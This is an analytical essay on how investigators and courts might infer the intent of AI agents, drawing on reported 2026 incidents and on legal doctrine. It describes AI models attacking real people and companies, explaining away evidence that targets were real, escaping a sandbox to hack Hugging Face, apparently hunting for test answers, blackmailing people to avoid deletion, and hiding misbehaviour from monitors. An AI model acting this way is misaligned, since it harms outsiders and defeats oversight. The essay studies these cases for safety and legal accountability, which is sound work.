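- Other language models did much of the classifying, and people could not check all of it. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than individual percentages.

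Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Anthropic was also judging its own product, so it had an obvious interest in finding a flaw that better training could fix rather than a model with goals of its own. Some of its findings went against that interest. It replaced a flattering explanation with a less flattering one, published the Mythos 5 record for others to study, and said it had been a mistake to remove some training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure. But outsiders still depend on Anthropic's choice of tests and on its access to the models.

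Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the incidents with wide access to records and staff. METR's other recent work on Anthropic does not provide the same check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on an internal company report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. METR's report of 5 November examined how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. It was separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

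Outside evidence on a different Mythos 5 incident comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, a news report by the Italian outlet TecnoAndroid, says that the institute explicitly told the model a real person was on the other side, and that the model's rate of attack did not fall. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the original action. Both results may be right, since the incidents and the wording differed, but Anthropic's result is then a much weaker reason to expect that telling the model the truth will stop it.

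Anthropic also tested its models in simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. The simulations cannot easily settle this, because the newer models caused severe harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

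### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

Simulations can also help test explanations of incidents at other companies. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent that attacks an outsider may be trying to do damage or only pursuing a high score on its task. Either motive would explain the attack, so investigators need other evidence to choose between them.

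Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack to see which of its own models would carry it out. No model could complete the task honestly, and Anthropic kept the technical steps easy so that the result would depend on the models' willingness rather than their skill.

The results offer some indirect support for an explanation based on scores. None of the released models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to get high scores by unintended means did so in 38 per cent of runs. Such training can therefore produce this kind of attack, but the results don't show that it did so at OpenAI, whose models and training are different.

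### The danger of seeing too much

All these investigations describe models as wanting, believing or making excuses, and some researchers think such language is used too readily. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not share, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, as admirers thought, or simply noticed some water and then a bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test, and they warn AI researchers against doing the same.

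These errors are easier to make in staged experiments. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, researchers often deliberately introduce threats of shutdown or chances to evade oversight to see what a model will do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one such experiment, in which, in 86 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. Its instructions included a sentence telling it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that sentence, the figure was 18 per cent. That is still worrying, but a reader who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how readily the model resorts to blackmail.

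Forensics researchers accept much of this criticism. The essay concedes that a model may be "split-brained", with one part driving an action while another represents disapproval of it, so there may be no single belief to discover. It therefore uses "motivation" to mean only a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. The researchers also look for agreement between independent tests, which is a good answer to the complaint about anecdotes. Tests on a model can be repeated many times with one detail changed, which was not possible with Washoe's encounter with the swan.

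On this thinner definition, a claim about motive is only as good as its predictions. The claim that Opus 4.7 continues unless someone makes clear that it lacks permission predicts its behaviour fairly well. Mythos 5 is harder to describe. If it believed the internet was simulated, it is unclear why clearer evidence made so little difference. The claim that it knew the internet was real does not explain why one plain sentence stopped the original action. Both of Anthropic's results fit the claim that it continues for as long as it can call the target simulated, but the reported AISI result suggests that it can keep calling the target simulated even after being told that a real person is involved.

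## Which criminal-law inferences apply to AI systems

The investigators who studied Claude Mythos 5 reasoned much as a criminal court would, but a court's inferences depend on generalisations about people. Lord Justice Bowen could safely assume that a lender was not "unlike the rest of his race". An AI system may not resemble people, so investigators need to check that each generalisation holds for the system before they rely on it.

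Lawyers also disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. The question took on practical importance in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' computers, because breaking into a computer is normally a crime only if somebody meant to do it.

### Whether an AI system can have an intention

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI agents do not have intentions in the way that people do, so laws that depend on intention might let their users escape liability. They would instead hold the people and companies behind an agent to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. In libel, for example, an American public figure who sues over a false story must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly ignored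 the possibility. Nobody can prove this of a language model that invents a story. But the rule exists so that fear of a lawsuit does not stop people from discussing public affairs, and a program has no such fear. Ayres and Balkin therefore compare the false story to a defective product, and would encourage companies to take precautions such as filters.

This is a sensible way to decide who pays for the damage, but riskier in a criminal trial. One of the standards they mention presumes that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The House of Lords applied that rule to Jim Smith, and Parliament later abolished it. An engineer who faces prison for what an agent did should be able to argue, as Smith did, that he did not foresee it.

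Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, take a different view of intent but reach a similar practical result. They argue that legal intent has never simply meant a person's actual mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said it was a joke, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also attribute intentions to companies. On this view, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the system has a mind, and then hold the people or company behind it responsible. Gervais and Nay do not want AI systems to become legal persons.

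The rule in *Zehmer* suits contracts better than crimes. A buyer has to rely on what a seller appears to mean, so it is fair to hold the seller to it. But a man who jokes about killing his wife has not plotted to kill her, however serious he sounded. *Sandstrom* also bars American prosecutors from substituting what an ordinary person would have had in mind for the defendant's actual purpose.

Gervais and Nay support their view with an experiment on persistence, which courts often treat as a sign of purpose. In 50 trials, they told an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, then sabotaged its work with four kinds of obstacles, including missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when it faced all four obstacles at once,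 apparently because it abandoned the failing tools and started again with a different approach, such as another programming language.

The experiment shows that an agent can pursue a goal flexibly, but the researchers knew the goal because they had supplied it. An investigator usually has to infer an unknown goal from conduct, and persistence helps much less with that.

### Asking whether the agent would still have acted

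A formal definition of intention could help, if investigators can test it. Hal Ashton proposed several requirements for a definition that suits algorithms. For example, the agent must foresee that its action can cause the result, and if it intends a goal, it must also intend the steps it takes to get there. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that meets these requirements. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

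Their example of a side effect is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurance pays £10,000 and the garage is worth £4,000 to him:

- As things stand, burning the garage gives him £10,000 and leaving it alone gives him £4,000, so he burns it.
- If the insurance company were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him £14,000. He would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the insurance money.
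- If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him only £4,000. He would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The definition therefore covers purpose but not oblique intention. An English jury could still find that Bob intended to destroy the car, since he knew the fire would destroy it.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine a woman who gives to charity because she wants to help, wants to look good and wants a tax deduction. She would still give if only one of these outcomes were guaranteed even if she didn't. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make her stop giving if all of them were guaranteed. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, is not in that set.

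For an AI system, nobody can look up the values in such a calculation. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the test, in which an investigator guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice in altered circumstances and changes its behaviour only when it gains by it. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

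The test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level, so the aim of getting the coin could not by itself explain its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. In ordinary levels, both would avoid the same enemies and reach the same coin, so someone who looked only at persistence could not tell them apart.

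The test is harder to use on language models, because a sentence added to the prompt to change the outcome may also affect the model in other ways. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach him to make the explosive, since it refused once he already knew how. A far more likely explanation is that the word "C-4" alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An investigator could separate these explanations by mentioning C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refuses, the user's knowledge was not the reason.

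### Testing the inferences one by one

The table lists the main inferences from conduct and what an investigator would have to establish before relying on each one for an AI system.

| Evidence | What courts assume about people | What to establish about the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequences | They usually foresee obvious results | It predicted the result while it was acting |
| Deliberate ignorance | They may avoid checking what they suspect | It treated the fact as probable and passed up an easy check for that reason |
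| Repeated incidents | They rarely have the same strange accident many times | The incidents had no innocent cause in common |
| Concealment | They hide what they expect others to punish | It hides harmful actions more than harmless ones |
| Preparation | They seldom take trouble for no reason | Which of several possible aims the steps served |
| Confession | They seldom lie to their own cost | Its account survives changes in the question |
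| A company's systems | Its managers notice results and can change course | What the developers knew and left in place |

An AI system may know a great deal and still fail to foresee an obvious result. An investigator can show fresh copies of the model the same situation and ask what will happen, but a correct answer proves only that the model could have predicted the harm. The copy that caused the harm may have been too occupied with its task to predict it, as Smith said he was occupied with his escape.

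Even real foresight of a result does not show that the system wanted it. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon operating on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Death is the natural and probable consequence of the operation, but the robot is trying to prevent it.

Willful blindness requires that a person believe a fact is probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Mythos 5's conduct resembles this, because it repeatedly explained away evidence that its targets were real, but a model may skip a check merely because checking takes effort. An investigator could test for deliberate avoidance by giving the agent a quick way to find out whether a target is real, and varying whether it would have to stop if the target were real. Suppose it checks in 80 per cent of runs when it can continue either way, but in only 20 per cent when a real target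 would mean stopping. Effort cannot explain the difference, because the check is equally easy in both cases. The result would be good evidence that the model avoided finding out, but not that it already believed the target was probably real.

Repeated incidents are much weaker evidence of intent when they involve copies of the same AI model. In *Woods*, the prosecution could argue that so many children in one foster mother's care were unlikely to have stopped breathing by chance. But copies of a model share the same training and often the same instructions, so an innocent error in one is likely to appear in the others. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that training has left a model prone to misread a certain instruction, and that a model with this flaw always misreads it. The probability that ten copies all misread it is then 1 in 1,000. Someone who assumed the errors were independent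 would calculate 1 in 10³⁰ and wrongly conclude that the copies must have acted intentionally.

Rerunning a task is still useful for measuring how often a model does something. Courts distrust arguments from a defendant's tendencies partly because jurors may punish him for his record. That concern does not apply to engineers, who want to know a model's tendencies. However, the frequency of a behaviour does not explain why the model does it, and that frequency may change with the task.

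When a person hides something, fear of punishment is often a good explanation, but a model may hide things because training rewarded it for doing so. If developers penalise a model each time a monitor catches it misbehaving, it can improve its score by behaving better or by misbehaving where it isn't monitored. Concealment may then be a habit that reveals little about any particular action. If a model concealed 30 in 100 harmful actions and 25 in 100 harmless ones, concealment would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 for harm. Openness is also weak evidence of innocence, because a model that expects no punishment has no reason to hide. If a human burglar acted openly, jurors might at least wonder whether he thought he had permission.

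Preparation is better evidence of what an agent intends to do than of why it intends to do it. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that resists being switched off, but only because it has to stay on to fetch coffee. Someone who saw only the resistance might think that the robot's goal was to survive. Their test distinguishes the two goals, because a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will stop resisting once the coffee has arrived.

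The same reasoning helps with the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the intruder had opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested links to hacking tests, including the one OpenAI was running. The investigators concluded that the agent was probably looking for the test's answers. Its choice of datasets is good evidence for this, because a vandal or an ordinary thief would have had little reason to pick those five. OpenAI could test the explanation by rerunning the agent with the answers already in its files. If the agent still broke in, it probably had some other reason.

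Courts trust confessions mainly because people rarely risk prison by lying about themselves. A model faces no comparable risk, and Anthropic found that its models' answers changed with the wording of the question. But investigators can measure this effect by asking a thousand fresh copies of a model a neutral question and another thousand a leading one. The detectives who questioned Adrian Thomas could not make this comparison, because they had only one suspect and had already told him what to say by the second session.

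The approach courts take to a company's systems is the easiest to apply to AI, because it does not require finding one person who had the intent. When several AI agents work together, a court can ask what the developers set them up to do, what the developers learned about the results and whether they changed the setup. It need not decide which agent formed a plan. The answers are evidence about the developers and do not show what the agents were aiming at.

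### Explaining behaviour and assigning blame

Someone investigating an AI system can rerun events with one detail changed and get a rough reading of the system's internal activity, which no court can do. But the jurors who tried Woolmington could fill gaps in the evidence with what they knew of jealousy and panic from their own lives. An investigator who fills gaps in a model's record by assuming human feelings may just be guessing. The jurors were also judging one man, who was the same person at trial as he had been in his mother-in-law's house. A model can behave very differently after a small change to its instructions, and its developers may retrain it before the investigation ends. A claim about Claude's goals therefore needs to specify the version, its instructions and the situation.

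These limits matter less if the purpose is to prevent the next incident. An explanation is useful to engineers if it correctly predicts what a model will do, even if nobody can say whether the model really had an intention. Engineers can also act on much weaker evidence than a criminal court, which needs to be about 91 per cent sure under the ten-to-one weighting of mistakes. If leaving a dangerous model in use is ten times as bad as needlessly retraining a safe one, engineers should act once the probability that a model is dangerous passes 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

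Blaming an AI system requires more than inferring its intent. Courts punish people partly because they deserve it and partly to deter others. It is unclear whether a model can deserve punishment, and threatening it with prison is pointless when its developers can change its behaviour directly. Developers and their employers can be deterred, so it is usually more useful for a criminal court to ask what they intended.

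### What the developers intended

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's briefing (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), describes OpenAI's test of its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet, and two days later they broke into Hugging Face.

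OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but only inside the test. That request alone does not show that OpenAI intended them to hack anything outside it.

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports a counterargument from the law professor Paul Ohm. He told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would produce something like a criminal indictment, complete with a confession. He is right that an employee's intent could make the company guilty under *New York Central*. But the replacement assumes that an AI agent can have intent as an employee can, which is in dispute. Mondaq's *agentic ai and the looming problem of criminal scienter* points out that a company's criminal liability depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees", and that an AI system does not have intent in the usual sense.

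Courts could fill this gap by accepting Gervais and Nay's functional view and treating the agent's apparent purpose as the company's. But a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution could then be guilty of intentional hacking, because American law can convict a company even if it forbade what its employee did. Prosecutors would also have to show that the agent meant to benefit the company. That could be difficult if the agent stole the answers to a test, because the theft would make the test worthless to the company running it.

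Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could rely on recklessness instead. One part of the CFAA covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet might be reckless. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, raises the strong objection that even this offence requires intentional access, so recklessness about the damage is not enough.

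The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not remove this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In 2021, a court allowed a claim against Porsche to proceed over a remote update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. But Morris's program was built to spread, and Porsche chose to send its update to the car, so both defendants had arranged for their software to reach other people's machines. OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to keep its models away from such machines.

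Former prosecutors disagree about how far the law reaches. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Michael Zweiback says the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj calls it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended their agents' attacks, and thinks even an agent's own intention would be hard to attribute to them. Leonard Bailey, who led the department's cybersecurity unit, says he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

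That awareness may become easier to prove with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company could claim not to know that its agents might do this, and that any later break-in is at least "knowing". This goes too far, because knowing that something can happen is different from knowing that it will. If 1 in 10,000 test runs ends in a break-in, a company that starts one run has good reason to expect no harm, but a company that starts 100,000 independent runs can expect about ten break-ins and be more than 99.9 per cent sure of at least one.

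Even then, "knowledge" fits poorly, because the builders of a long tunnel may be almost certain that some worker will die, yet nobody concludes that they have committed murder. It is better to ask whether the company had a good enough reason to take the risk and did enough to reduce it, which is a question about recklessness. Repeated incidents make recklessness much easier to prove, but they do not prove the intentional access that the CFAA requires.

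Experts do not always distinguish these mental states. Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur". Under the Model Penal Code, that is much closer to knowledge than to recklessness. A company that thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a break-in, and ran the test anyway for no good reason, could be reckless without being certain that a break-in would occur.

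The evidence on this point will come mostly from company records. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down the risks, the precautions and the names of those who approved them before reducing a model's safeguards, since such a record can answer a charge of recklessness. The record can also prove that the company knew about the danger, but it should still help the defense if the company assessed the risk honestly and took good precautions. Deliberately avoiding the assessment invites an argument that the company was willfully blind.

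### Lawsuits, investigations and a bill

State officials and campaigners have so far relied mainly on civil claims. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) describes two. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law and other laws. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The non-profit's suit may force a court to decide whether access by an AI agent counts as access by its developer.

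California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK, he alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. He also alleges that when an agent escaped on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, those two hours are better evidence of the company's state of mind than the escape itself. Similarly, the Bank of New England's first missed reports were weaker evidence than its silence after officers had warned it. But a slow reaction can come from confusion as well as from indifference.

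Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had allegedly entered banks' networks. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành xâm nhập* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that she had not yet decided whether to bring charges. The FBI's director has suggested that the bureau focus on people who create such models to commit crimes, which would leave out every developer whose agent escaped during a test.

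Congress could change the mental state that the law requires. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which was still only a proposal when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed it on 9 November. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for the people who run agents and the people who develop them:

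- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable, in criminal as well as civil law, for failing to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

The rule for operators, as MeriTalk summarises it, seems to require that the agent itself be reckless. A court would then have to decide whether a program can consciously disregard a risk, which is the question Ayres and Balkin hoped to avoid. It would be simpler to ask whether the operator was reckless in running the agent.

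The developer's rule avoids that problem but sets a low standard for a crime. Murphy says the heads of AI companies could face prison, but "had reason to know" describes someone who should have noticed a danger, which is negligence. Negligence is a reasonable basis for making a company pay for the damage. For prison, it would be fairer to require proof that the person was actually aware of the risk. Prosecutors should find awareness much easier to prove after the incidents of 2026.
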